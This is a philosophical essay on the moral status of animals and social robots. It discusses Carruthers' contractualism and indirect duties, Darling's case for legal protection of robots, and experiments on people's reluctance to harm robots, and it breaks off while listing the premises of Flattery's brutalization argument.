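Rawls's set-up might include animals if some of the people behind the veil acted as their trustees, much as a lawyer can represent a pet dog in a dispute over its dead owner's will. Carruthers objects that trustees without moral beliefs would have no reason to accept anything less than equal standing, which is far more than most people think animals should have. He adds that it would be hard to refuse trustees to plants, mountains and ancient buildings. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, he considers the reply that a building has no interests to represent. He answers that a tree at least has a good of its own, and that a contract giving basic rights to trees would be absurd.

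His main objection is that nobody behind the veil has a motive for appointing the trustees. A person would appoint them only if she already believed that animals deserved protection, but the contract is supposed to settle who deserves it. The account would be circular, since morality would then be the set of rules acceptable to agents who already believed that animals have moral standing.

Humphreys (2008), in *Contractarianism*, replies that someone can act on behalf of animals without being biased in her judgments. She adds that giving weight to animals' interests would not mean treating them as we treat humans, because their needs differ. Both points concern how trustees would behave once in place, so they don't answer the question of motive. Carruthers had already allowed for different needs, since he says that equal standing would not give a dog the right to own property.

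In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan proposes a way to include animals in the contract without trustees. He argues that if the contractors may not know their own character, plans or social position, there is no good reason to let them know their species. A contractor who might turn out to be a hen would then want rules that protect hens.

Carruthers objects that Regan takes the veil too literally, as if disembodied souls were waiting to learn which bodies they would get. For Rawls, the veil is only a device for setting aside knowledge that might bias the result. But he admits that this doesn't defeat Regan's argument, because a person could set aside the fact that she is a rational agent just as she sets aside her sex. His main reply is that contractualism could then no longer explain where morality comes from and why anyone cares about it. He thinks people have moral rules because they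 need terms on which to live together, and follow them because they want to justify themselves to others in terms those others could freely accept. He thinks this desire is innate and that evolution favoured it because it helped our species to survive. Contractors who had to ignore their own rational agency would no longer be working out terms for living together that they could justify to one another in this way.

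The later essay adds that the veil hides only what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, and that most people do not regard species as irrelevant. This reply is weak on its own, since people who thought race relevant could have designed a veil that left race visible. Carruthers therefore turns to Scanlon's version, which can explain why race and sex are excluded. Women would veto a rule that favoured men, and men would veto the reverse. Nobody has a similar reason to veto a rule that favours humans over animals, but only because animals have no veto, and Regan was asking why that should count against them. Norcross (2000), in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, objects more generally that all the well-known versions of social contract theory beg the question against the moral standing of animals.

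Humphreys discusses Mark Rowlands's defence of the wider veil. Rowlands argues that a contractor can choose as if she were not human without imagining what it is like to be a cow. He says such a contractor would abolish factory farming, because people would lose very little by giving up meat compared with what the animals suffer. Humphreys shares his sympathies but thinks the idea is barely coherent, since nobody can choose rationally while imagining that she is not rational. Rowlands has the stronger argument here, because a person can set aside a fact without imagining what it would be like if things were otherwise, as a juror does when she disregards a confession she has heard.

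The dispute is over the purpose of the veil. The veil should hide species if it is meant to show what would be fair to every creature whose life can go well or badly, but hiding species has no point if the veil is meant to set terms between beings who can justify themselves to one another. Carruthers assumes the second view and says that he is not defending contractualism in the essay. Swanson (2011), in *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, keeps the contract but changes who is party to it. She draws on C. Tucker and C. MacDonald, who base the criteria for a contracting agent on three characteristics that animals have, and concludes that contractualism gives animals full moral standing.

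### Babies, the senile and everyone else who cannot sign

The premises that exclude animals also seem to exclude babies, people with severe intellectual disabilities and people with advanced dementia. Carruthers thinks this threatens his theory more than the problem of animals does, because our convictions about these people are firmer. For example, nobody would accept testing detergents on people with dementia.

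Carruthers rejects two quick ways to extend the contract's protection to children and senile people. The first is Rawls's, in which the contractors choose on behalf of whole family lines. In Scanlon's version of the contract, however, people who will never have children could reject a rule designed for parents. The second is that any of us may become senile and would want protection. But many people say they hope someone will kill them quickly if that happens. Carruthers also doubts that a person survives losing so much memory, belief and character. If the senile person is no longer the one who made the contract, the one who made it had no self-interested reason to protect him.

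The first argument Carruthers accepts is a slippery slope argument. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or mild forgetfulness from dementia. A theorist could coherently give people rights in proportion to their rationality, but most people are not theorists. A public rule that denied rights to some human beings would invite others to deny them to people of low intelligence or to anyone they considered deviant. The contractors can foresee this, so they will protect all human beings. Carruthers thinks excluding animals carries no such risk, because the boundary between humans and other animals is obvious to everyone.

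His second argument concerns social stability. People care about their children and aged parents as much as they care about anything, and could not live under a rule that gave those relatives no standing. Protecting a baby only as something its parents value would not be enough. Suppose you park your cherished Mercedes in the entrance to a mine, as you do every week, and I am trapped inside and would have to wait five days to get out. I may wreck the car to escape, and you would have to admit I had acted reasonably, but no parent could accept the destruction of a child on the same grounds. In the later essay, he imagines a state that harvests the organs of the senile and compensates their families, and he argues that the families would fight and others would join them.

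A third argument, in *Contractualism and Character*, relies on our shared human form. A moaning old woman looks and sounds much like any other person in pain, so someone who learns to ignore her is likely to ignore other people's suffering too. In the lecture notes, Carruthers says such a person might become a "moral monster".

One objection is that many societies have practised infanticide, yet remained stable and treated the children they kept tenderly. Carruthers answers that custom and religion sustained those practices, whereas modern rules have to survive open criticism. Most of these societies were also close to starvation, and they usually let infants die rather than killing them. People who fully accept a child's standing may still be unable to keep the child alive.

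He does not think any of this helps animals. He says that not all people become attached to pets, and that the attachment rarely goes as deep as attachment to family. Animal liberation activists have used violence, but they act on a moral belief, and contractors are not allowed to start from anyone's moral beliefs. He suggests that the contractors might arrange society so that people do not form attachments to animals that would distort their moral decisions.

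David Boonin-Vail (1994), in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, replies that either babies and animals both have moral standing or neither does. Carruthers holds that having standing in a contractualist theory simply means being covered by the rules that the contractors have reason to adopt. He therefore rejects the objection that he has only shown that it is useful to treat babies *as if* they had standing. But in his account of character, he also holds that the contractors have reason to want people who care about animals for the animals' own sake. Boonin-Vail concludes that animals have standing in the same way, and that if Carruthers calls their standing a useful illusion, he ought to say the same of babies' standing.

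William Robinson (1994), in his *Commentary* on the article, pointed out that Carruthers discusses these human beings in terms of rights and animals in terms of cruelty and sympathy. In his *Reply*, Boonin-Vail accepted that contractors would place more restrictions on the treatment of humans than of animals. But he insisted that a being either has some direct standing or has none, and that animals have some if babies do.

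Robinson's distinction gives Carruthers a reply. A rule that gives the baby a claim differs from a policy of encouraging warm feelings toward the cat, and people can act for the sake of something without giving it a claim. But Boonin-Vail is right that the baby's claim depends entirely on its usefulness to rational agents. Carruthers agrees in the later essay, though he denies that this makes infants second-class moral citizens, because they end up with the same protection.

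This protection depends on how people respond to those it covers. An orphan whom nobody wants has no relatives who will fight for her, so the argument from social stability does not directly protect her. She depends on the slippery slope argument and the appeal to human form. Yet Carruthers thinks some lines can be drawn safely through a continuum. He says there is no clear boundary between a foetus and a baby, but that a rule permitting early abortion would be easy to defend against abuse, because people do not naturally respond to an early foetus as they do to a baby. In that case the slippery slope argument rests mostly on natural sympathy, and a contractualist can say little more than that the orphan is safe as long as people sympathize with her. Norcross concludes more generally that contract theory cannot explain why severely disabled humans should count for more than animals with similar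 minds.

### The feelings of animal lovers

Because animals are outside the contract, any duty regarding them has to be indirect. One such duty comes from property rights. If I kill your dog, I wrong you, as I would by setting fire to your car. But property rights don't protect wild animals, and they don't protect your dog from you.

Carruthers makes more progress by appealing to the distress many people feel when animals suffer. The owner of a beautiful old building may have a duty not to deface it because the public cares about it, and people may likewise have a duty to animal lovers not to make animals suffer without a strong reason. This explains why an animal's interests cannot outweigh serious human interests, just as the owner may alter the building if he has nowhere else to live.

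At first Carruthers limits this duty to what happens in public. He would tell someone who objects to factory farms the same thing he would tell someone upset by other people's unusual sex lives: "If it upsets you, don't think about it". Boonin-Vail thinks a contractualist cannot say this. Behind the veil, a contractor does not know whether he will be a person who prefers meat sauce to tomato sauce or one who cannot stop thinking about the animals, and the second person stands to lose more. Boonin-Vail does not think the same reasoning would forbid homosexuality, because the contractors would have to compare the losses in each case, and a ban would harm gay people far more than toleration harms those who disapprove.

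Boonin-Vail reports a dilemma that Robinson posed for Carruthers. If the distress depends on a moral belief about animals, the contractors are not allowed to assume that belief. If it is only an emotional reaction, it is weaker when the suffering is out of sight. Boonin-Vail answered that contractors without moral beliefs can still predict that they will have some once the veil lifts. Carruthers' remarks about violent activists suggest he would respond that if the contractors had to accommodate every moral belief people might come to hold, any group could win protection for its cause by being sufficiently upset about it.

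Carruthers himself thinks that the feelings of animal lovers cannot fully explain why cruelty to animals is wrong, and he uses the example of Astrid to show this. Astrid is a very rich woman who is tired of life on Earth and leaves in a rocket that will carry her out of the solar system for good. She has no radio, so nobody will ever know what she does on board. She has brought a cat and the *Mona Lisa*, which she owns. When she gets bored, she throws darts at the painting, and then she ties the cat to the wall and throws darts at it instead. Carruthers is prepared to grant that she does nothing wrong to the painting, or at least nothing worse than taking it with her. But he is sure that it is wrong to throw darts at the cat, and the feelings of animal lovers cannot explain why, since they will never find out.

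Astrid is in the same position as the castaway with his goats. Kant can say that she breaches a duty to herself. Humphreys raises the same difficulty with a whole society of Cartesians, who believe that animals are machines. Nothing that happened to an animal would upset them, so an account based on people's distress would let them do whatever they liked to it.

### What an act shows about a person

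Carruthers' second ground appeals to character. To show that we sometimes condemn an act purely for what it reveals about the agent, he changes Astrid's story so that her grandfather is on board and dies. Out of boredom, she cuts up his body and feeds the pieces to the cat. She harms nobody, and violates no right because he had often told her that he did not care what happened to his corpse. Yet the act seems wrong. Carruthers explains that people everywhere treat a corpse as an image of the dead person, and that Astrid's act shows contempt for her grandfather or for human beings in general. In the later essay, he also tells the story with a hired servant, in case readers think the act is wrong because of family duties.

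Carruthers's everyday example is Jane, a doctor at a medical conference. She is sitting in a hotel bar full of other doctors when a man collapses with what looks like a heart attack. Jane stays in her seat because she is lazy. She knows others will help him, and they do. The man had no claim on her in particular, so she has neither harmed him nor violated his rights. Carruthers thinks she has still acted very wrongly, because a decent person would have felt some impulse to get up.

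These cases show at most that we judge people in this way, and a contractualist needs a reason why we should. Carruthers answers that people act mostly from habit and impulse, so contractors who want certain rules kept should also want people to have the dispositions that lead them to keep those rules. People also need help from one another, which a rule cannot easily provide. If my wallet were stolen and everyone had a duty to give me the bus fare, I would receive far more than I needed. The contractors would do better to agree that everyone should develop a general readiness to help others and to sympathize with their suffering.

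The consequences of a trait therefore matter when the agents make the contract. After that, Carruthers judges people by whether they have the trait, not by the good or harm it does on a particular occasion. Astrid, like everyone else, had a duty to become the sort of person others could live with, and her cruelty shows that she did not do her share. He says a utilitarian would have to find nothing wrong with what she does to the corpse, since no harm will follow from it.

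This is an ingenious way to condemn private cruelty without giving the cat any standing, and it might also cover cruelty to a robot, because it concerns the agent's traits. But it fits Astrid less well than Carruthers thinks. A volunteer firefighter who skips every drill lets the others down even if there is never a fire, but he no longer does so once he has resigned and moved to another country. Astrid, too, has left everyone who could rely on her sympathy. Carruthers wanted to save the intuition that it is wrong for her to throw darts at the cat. Throwing them may prove that she neglected her character while she lived on Earth, but then the wrong was the neglect, and the dart-throwing is only evidence of it.

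Carruthers says a cruel character is bad because it is likely to lead to cruelty to people, so his account also requires that cruelty to animals come from the same trait. His evidence for this in the essay is slight. An officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals told him that the society had collected a great deal of material showing that people who are cruel to animals also tend to be cruel to people.

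### Technicians, farm-hands and butchers

Carruthers then limits the duty severely. What an act shows about a person depends on its motive and circumstances. In his example, Candy lives with her grandfather in a Canadian cabin that is covered by snow for two months every winter, except for a small window under the eaves. When he dies and his body begins to smell, she cuts it up and throws the pieces out of the window. She does roughly what Astrid did, for a reason much less serious than survival, but nobody would conclude that she did not love him.

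Carruthers takes Candy's case to show that an act can be separated from the bad attitude it would normally express, and he applies this to animals. Laboratory technicians who test detergents on animals may become hardened to the animals' pain, but he sees little reason to expect them to be less kind to people. The same goes for farm-hands whose work makes animals suffer. These workers are earning a living, and he thinks almost any legitimate, non-trivial motive is enough to separate what they do from a cruel disposition. He adds that most animals look and behave very differently from human beings, which makes it easy to keep attitudes to the two apart, so a brutal butcher can be a loving parent.

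In Carruthers's view, a driver acts wrongly if he runs over a dog and leaves it howling because he is late for the hairdresser. People who hunt for sport also act wrongly, because they enjoy domination and may be strengthening traits that make them treat people worse. But Carruthers does not think that others may step in to stop the hunt, since we do not usually force people to improve their characters before they have violated anyone's rights. He also thinks that killing an animal painlessly need not be wrong at all. When we sympathise with someone who has died, we think of the plans that death cut short, and he believes that animals have no such plans.

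Carruthers considers the objection that racists can also separate their attitudes, and may be callous to black people while behaving impeccably to other whites. He replies that racists mistreat people who have moral standing, so the wrong is direct and needs no argument about character. This is a fair reply about what makes racism wrong, but the example still raises doubts about his psychological claim. He relied on the shared human form to explain why indifference to babies or senile people would spread, yet racists can keep their sympathies apart even when their victims share that form.

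The duty also varies with culture. Western families treat pets as honorary members, and few city dwellers have contact with any other animals. Children often first learn what cruelty is when somebody tells them not to pull the cat's whiskers. In such a society, a person who torments a cat has probably learned to ignore something that he ought to notice in people. Carruthers thinks that where people do not keep pets or use animals to teach children morals, someone might slowly strangle a dog to improve the meat without showing any cruelty. The later essay therefore places Western attitudes to animals in the conventional part of morality, since nothing in human nature would make all rational agents insist on them.

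Boonin-Vail argues that even these few duties commit Carruthers to more than he wants. People on factory farms need to earn a living, but they are usually choosing between one job and another. If a man joined a company because it advertises on even-numbered pages of the phone book, his reason for choosing it would be trivial even though it pays him. For workers who have no alternative, the contractors can ask whether an economy should contain such jobs. Boonin-Vail's better point is about customers, whom Carruthers does not discuss. Someone who buys meat lasagne when he could have vegetable lasagne is not earning a living, and paying others to do what he could not bear to watch does not make him less indifferent to it. Robinson answered that contractors have less to fear from indifferent people than from brutal ones, but Carruthers condemns the driver on his way to the hairdresser, who is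 merely indifferent.

Carruthers admires people who are distressed by animal suffering, yet finds no fault with those who have grown used to it at work. He thinks these views are compatible because the contexts differ. Sympathy for animals, he argues, is admirable until it gets in the way of something that matters more directly, such as a person's livelihood. He therefore values the animal lovers' distress more than a prude's, and withdraws the advice not to think about it. His new advice is "If it upsets you, think about something more important", meaning human hunger and pollution.

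His two claims are consistent if the technician still feels for the animals but has a good reason to carry on, like a nurse who gives a child a painful injection. Carruthers comes close to this when he says that farm-hands should keep the pain to a minimum where they can do so without great sacrifice. But he also allows the technicians to become desensitised, and a person who no longer notices pain is not overriding his sympathy for a good reason. If a technician can lose his sympathy for animals entirely and remain kind to people, then Astrid might have done the same, and we could infer nothing from her darts about how she treated people on Earth. Her motive is trivial, but if she is a convinced contractualist who thinks that the cat has no more standing than the painting, she may regard both as amusements and still be devoted to her friends.

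Carruthers can say this is unlikely in a culture like ours, where the two attitudes usually go together. He also thinks the connection is already too strong, and he hopes popular concern for animals will decline. If it declined far enough, Astrid's treatment of the cat would no longer show a bad character, and his theory would give no reason to object to it. Most people who condemn her would not expect the wrongness of what she did to depend on how much other people care about animals.

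## Darling's case for protecting social robots

If the wrongness of private cruelty depends on how much people care about its victims, a machine that people care about might come to deserve some protection even though it feels nothing. Kate Darling, a legal scholar at the MIT Media Lab, considers a legal version of this idea in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She asks whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for some of them, similar to the laws against animal abuse. Darling presented the paper at the We Robot conference in Miami and published it in 2016 in the collection *Robot Law*.

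The kind of law Darling considers would limit what people may do to a robot, but for the sake of other people. In Kant's terms, the duty would be with regard to the robot, not owed to it. Darling does not claim that robots feel anything. In her paper's abstract, as reproduced in *Silicon Rights* (2012), a post on a law academic's blog, she calls legal debate about robots with human-like thought or emotion "premature". She later changed "legal rights" in her title to "legal protection", which suits the proposal better. She presents her analysis as a basis for discussion, and does not draft a statute or insist that anyone should pass one.

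### Which robots she means

Darling's paper, as summarised in Gizmodo's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?*, concerns robots designed to interact with people and draw an emotional response from them. Sony's robot dog AIBO and the toy dinosaur Pleo clearly fit this description, unlike a welding arm in a car factory.

People also grow attached to machines that nobody designed for the purpose. In a 2013 talk at Harvard's Berkman Center, which Zuckerman wrote up in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, Darling gave three reasons. People bond more strongly with physical objects than with things on a screen. They respond to anything that seems to move by itself, so they name their robot vacuum cleaner and feel bad when it gets stuck in the curtains. And some robots mimic expressions that people associate with feelings. Darling described a mine-clearing robot, shaped like a stick insect,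 that lost one of its six legs each time it set off a mine. The colonel in charge called off the exercise because he thought it "inhumane" to continue with a robot reduced to two or three legs.

Darling admits that it would be difficult to define "social robot" in law, especially while the technology is changing quickly, and the colonel's robot shows one reason why. Protecting only robots whose makers meant them to be liked would leave out machines that people care about just as much, but protecting every robot that people care about would include machines they ought to treat as tools. Darling wants to exclude military robots. She told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that soldiers treat bomb-disposal robots rather like pets, and that there are stories of people risking their lives to save one. She wants the armed forces to describe such robots only in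 impersonal terms. Darling thinks that whether a robot should be treated as only a tool depends on the robot, whereas Neil Richards and Bill Smart, who also write on robot law, warn against treating any robot as more than a tool.

A statute would also have to define the "death" or "mistreatment" of a robot. Darling expects that lawyers could settle many of these questions by analogy with animal abuse law, but some have no parallel there, such as whether a smashed robot has died if its owner can load its memory into a new body. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, Darling (2021) recalls a 2015 video in which Boston Dynamics engineers kicked their doglike robot Spot, which scrambled to stay upright. The video upset many viewers, but the kick tested the robot's balance, and a simple ban on kicking robots would have outlawed it.

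### Attachment, hardening and children

Darling's case starts from the attachments people already have. In the Berkman talk, she said we protect animals partly because we see an attack on an animal as an attack on the people who value it. Our rules about animals also vary with our affections. Americans eat cows but not horses, while many Europeans will eat both. In a passage quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), she reasons that if society wants to protect animals out of attachment, regardless of their capacities, it may want to protect social robots for the same reason.

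People's attachment to animals explains why the law treats horses better than cows, but it explains less well why the law forbids cruelty at all. Most people who object to tormenting a stray dog that nobody loves would say they object because the dog suffers, and a robot does not suffer. Darling's conclusion avoids this objection only because she supports a law protecting robots on the condition that people want one.

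Suppose most people do want a law protecting social robots. On one view Darling describes, laws should reflect what most people prefer, so legislators should respond to the demand. On another, laws should guide behaviour for the good of society, so legislators have to weigh the costs and benefits. Even then, she argues, ignoring strong feelings can lead people to break the law or take "justice" into their own hands. Carruthers would resist this, since he denies that strong feeling is enough to justify a rule. But Darling claims only that if there is an easy way to adjust the law to people's preferences, it may be worth taking.

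Her second argument is Kant's. In the passage that *Silicon Rights* quotes, she writes that our actions toward non-humans "reflect our morality" and that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons". She says this extends logically to robotic companions. The first claim is that our actions are evidence of what we are already like, and the second is that they change us. She seems mainly to mean the second, since in the Berkman talk she quoted the line from Kant's lectures about cruelty making a man hard in his dealings with men. She does not use the duty to oneself that Kant relied on in §17. Whether the argument extends to robots depends on whether hurting a robot affects people's feelings in the way that hurting an animal is supposed to, which is a question for psychologists rather than a matter of logic.

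The third argument concerns children. Gizmodo quotes Darling's description of parents who rush to stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet. They want to save an expensive toy, but they also do not want the child to learn behaviour that would be harmful elsewhere, because a small child could easily equate kicking the robot with kicking a cat or another child. Parents can deal with this at home but not on a playground, where a child might watch older children "torture" a robot like the one he loves. Darling suggests that a general rule against such treatment would set an example and keep him from seeing it.

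This argument rests on a much weaker psychological claim than Kant's. It assumes only that young children confuse lifelike robots with living things, not that cruelty to robots hardens people who know the difference. It therefore supports a narrower law, restricting what people do to robots in front of children. At the Berkman talk, Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project asked whether we should then worry about people torturing stuffed animals. Darling replied that, according to the psychologist Sherry Turkle, children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals.

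Darling also concedes that legal protection would have drawbacks. Some critics fear that social robots encourage a society that no longer distinguishes real from fake, and protection might speed the robots' spread by raising their market value. It could instead discourage useful research. It would also interfere with owners' property rights, and enforcing it would cost money. Companies could exploit people's bonds with their products. This danger seems especially serious because of how Darling picks out the robots to protect. If the law protected whatever arouses sympathy, a manufacturer could gain legal protection for a product by making it whimper.

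If a man buys a robot and smashes it alone in his cellar, nobody who loves the robot is there to be upset, and no child is watching. Only the Kantian argument, that hurting robots changes how people treat each other, gives much reason to interfere. The most intrusive part of any law protecting robots would therefore rest on that claim.

### The dinosaurs in Geneva

Darling became interested in the subject through a Pleo that she bought in 2008. When its sensors detect that someone has lifted it by the tail, it squirms, shakes its head and whimpers. She invited a friend to try this. Although she knew exactly what the toy would do, she soon asked him to put it down and began to comfort it.

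In early 2013, Darling and Hannes Gassert, an organiser of the Lift conference in Geneva, ran a workshop there with five Pleos and about 30 participants. Each of the five groups played with a robot, named it and made it a costume for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, Darling and Gassert had the groups tie their robots to the table legs and sent everyone out for coffee. When the participants came back, the pair said the robots had tried to escape and told the groups to punish them physically. A few people tapped their robots softly on the back. One woman swept hers into her arms, and another took out the batteries, sheepishly explaining that she wanted to spare it the pain.

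The organisers then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Everyone refused to hurt a Pleo, although the organisers had expected some participants to say that it was only a robot. A woman agreed to save her group's Pleo by smashing another group's, but she stopped mid-swing, petted it and gave up. Finally, Darling and Gassert threatened to destroy all the robots unless somebody took a hatchet to one. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo, and after he destroyed it the room observed a moment of silence that was only partly a joke.

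Darling writes that this demonstration "wasn't science". No comparison group had to smash a stuffed dinosaur, or a Pleo that nobody had named or dressed. The participants watched one another throughout, and refusing may have become part of the game. Darling mentions group dynamics and the price of the robots as possible explanations, though she thinks price is an unlikely one given what she saw.

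In the discussion afterwards, the participants said they felt uncomfortable mistreating the robots, but most thought legal protection would be completely ridiculous. They had just grown fond of a robot and watched someone destroy it, so their answer counts against an argument that depends on public demand. Darling compares their reaction to the early Western animal rights movement, when people agreed that cruelty felt wrong but resisted making it illegal.

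### Striking Frank

Darling then ran a formal experiment with two MIT colleagues, Nandy and Breazeal, reported in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015). They gave 101 people a mallet and asked them to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. They measured how long each person hesitated, and counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest recorded hesitation.

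The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. The Hexbug either moved or lay still while participants observed it. Some participants first read that it was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building. The rest read nothing. Everyone later filled in parts of a standard questionnaire on empathy.

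People who had no story hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who had read about Frank and 6.1 for those who had read about the nameless object. Both increases only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, on one-sided tests. Movement made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. When they looked at moving and motionless robots separately, they found a clear effect of the stories only for the motionless ones, where the average rose from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. They suggest that some participants disliked anything that scuttled, or that the toy's simple movements did not match its story.

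The researchers also found that participants who scored in the upper half on "empathic concern", a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for the lower half. Scores for identifying with fictional characters and for becoming distressed when others are in trouble made no significant difference. This is some evidence that people hesitated out of sympathy rather than because the toy looked valuable. A considerate person might also be slower to break other people's property, but that would apply with or without a story. With motionless robots, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation when there was a story (0.37) but not when there was none (−0.12).

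Darling has sometimes described these results more boldly than the paper supports. She told Lalji that the name and backstory had "a huge effect" on empathic people and that the others did not care either way. In her book, she stresses the effect of giving the Hexbug a name. But the story about the nameless object worked at least as well as the one about Frank, and the analysis of how empathy related to the stories' effect combined both stories. She also told Lalji that movement was probably the big driver of people's feelings for robots, but this experiment did not confirm that.

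### Shocks, scalpels and kicks

Other experimenters have found that people can feel for a robot and hurt it anyway. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter urged participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, put a robot in the stranger's place, and every participant went up to the highest voltage. They compare this with 40 per cent in Milgram's study, though the figure in his best-known version was about 65 per cent. According to a review of the research by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, the participants showed compassion for the robot and were generally uncomfortable, but they carried on.

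In *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, Bartneck and Hu told people to kill a small robot. Horstmann and colleagues report that all the participants hit it with a hammer, most while giggling or laughing. In Geneva, nobody would attack a robot until the organisers threatened all the robots. The Geneva participants had spent much of an hour playing with a cute robot dinosaur and could refuse together, but no one has compared the two situations directly, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

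These results are consistent with Darling's view that people empathise with robots, since the participants evidently did. Their implications for the Kantian argument are less clear, because we cannot tell from one laboratory session whether a person who pities the robot and shocks it anyway is practising the kind of disregard that Kant feared or simply understands that the robot cannot be hurt.

What a robot says can affect how people treat it when they have a free choice. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a robot and then gave them the chance to switch it off. They more often left it on when it objected. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until then and made an emotional plea. The researchers suspect that the plea clashed with the impression these people had formed. If so, people sometimes hesitate because they are puzzled,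 so how long they wait before striking a robot with a mallet is a less certain measure of sympathy.

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied what observers believe about a robot when someone hurts it. In two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, people read about a robot called George and his keeper, Dr Richardson, who regularly either oiled George's circuits or stabbed a scalpel into his sensors. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that George could feel pain. In the second experiment, the stabbing raised the average rating from 2.1 to 2.7 when George was described as able to detect and simulate emotions, and from 1.3 to 1.6 when he was not. Readers of both versions still mostly denied that he felt pain.

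The abuse did not significantly change the overall degree of mind that readers attributed to George. Wieringa and colleagues' analysis suggests that two opposite effects cancelled each other out. Readers who thought George could feel pain also credited him with more of a mind, but apart from this effect, the abuse made them credit him with less. The researchers suggest that people may deny a victim's mind to justify the harm, as many do with the animals they eat, though the data cannot confirm this.

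The abuse had a much larger effect on what readers thought of Richardson, whom they rated as far less kind and helpful in general. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a general aversion to harmful actions. The stories also gave him bad motives (envy of George's creator in one experiment, boredom in the other) and compared him with a man who took good care of the robot. Readers may therefore have been reacting to his envy as much as to the stabbing.

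A robot's appearance also seems to affect people's reactions. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), participants felt sympathy, though mild at most, for a mistreated robot but not for a computer treated the same way. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people laugh at, kick and push a two-legged robot or a humanoid. An earlier paper that appears to report on the same participants, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives their average anger as 3.0 for the spider, 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the humanoid.

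Shape may not explain the whole difference in viewers' reactions, because the acts differed too. Kicking a robot and laughing at it looks like bullying, while pulling off its legs can look like an engineering test, as several viewers assumed it was. The colonel at the minefield could not bear to watch much the same thing happen to a similar robot, but he was there in person, while the viewers saw strangers' robots on a screen.

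Yang and colleagues also asked viewers about morality and the law. People who saw the spider mostly called it property and rejected any special protection. Those who saw the more humanlike robots often judged the attackers instead, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Among the more socially conservative viewers of these robots, about 40 per cent favoured some form of protection. The more progressive ones tended to make protection conditional, for example on robots becoming sentient. Support was greater than Darling found in Geneva, but it depended heavily on the robot, and some of it depended on sentience, which she does not claim robots have.

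### Darling on the missing evidence

Many of these people believed that someone who hurts a robot is probably unkind to people as well. None of the researchers tested whether that is true, or whether hurting a robot changed how participants treated people afterward. They measured reactions to a single episode, often on a screen or on paper. To find out whether mistreating robots hardens people, researchers would have to let some participants do it, preferably many times, and then compare how they treat people with how other participants do. The 2015 study instead suggests that a person's empathy affects how they treat a robot.

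Darling saw this gap by 2015, when she told Lalji that she wanted to know whether robots could improve people's empathy, as therapy animals may, and whether brutalising a lifelike robot could reduce it. In most American states, she said, a report of animal abuse in a home with children automatically triggers a child-abuse investigation. Although her questions about robots were still open, she suggested that if people were brutalising robots at home, "we may want to keep an eye on their animals and children".

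In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling is more careful about this inference. She still cites the reporting laws, but says the link between animal abuse and violence toward people tells us little about desensitisation, because the abuse may only indicate that a person is violent. She says research is mixed on whether children who abuse animals become more violent. She also recalls telling Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knew whether violence toward robots was a healthy outlet, and he finished her sentence by asking whether it "just trains people's cruelty muscles".

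Her distinction between an indicator and a cause matters for her proposal. If a man who beats his robot dog is likely to be violent anyway, a social worker has a reason to check on his family, but a ban on beating robots would not make them safer and might remove a useful warning. A ban makes sense on Kantian grounds only if the beating itself makes him worse.

Darling also responds to the worry that sympathy for robots uses up concern that human beings need. She does not believe that empathy is limited in this way, and she cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino, who found that Americans with positive views on animal rights also tend to favour welfare for the poor and universal healthcare. This is a fair reply to the claim that concern for one group must reduce concern for another. But it does not support her own proposal, because generous people may simply be generous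 to everyone, and being kind to robots may not have made them more generous.

In the book, Darling wants rules on robots to be based on evidence about how robots change behaviour, not on intuition alone. But she doubts that research will ever fully settle the matter, and thinks the answer may not make much difference, because laws on robots, like laws on animals, may follow people's emotions whatever academics conclude. Her prediction about legislators may be right, but it does not justify the laws they would pass. It also returns her to the argument from attachment, which gives little reason to interfere with what an owner does in private.

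Darling says she would stop her own child from kicking a robot dog in the park, even leaving aside the damage to someone else's toy, because she does not want the child to learn that it is all right to kick living things. A parent can reasonably act on a hunch that the child might learn this, since the child loses almost nothing by being stopped. But a legislature would need to know whether the hunch is true before punishing adults for what they do to their own machines.

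## The brutalization argument for robots, premise by premise

Darling wrote that Kant's warning about cruelty to animals extends logically to robots, but she did not set out the steps of the argument. Flattery, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, sets them out in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. He defends the argument against most of its critics but concludes that its supporters should want fewer of the robots it would protect.

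### The steps

Flattery assumes for the sake of argument that a being has moral status if it can feel pleasure and pain, and that robots cannot. He then argues in three steps about "sentient-like" robots, meaning robots that look and behave like beings that can feel. The argument is easier to test if the claim about resemblance gets a line of its own:

1. Some robots look and behave like human beings or other animals that can feel.
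2. If people regularly mistreat such robots, they become more likely to mistreat human beings.
3. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat human beings.
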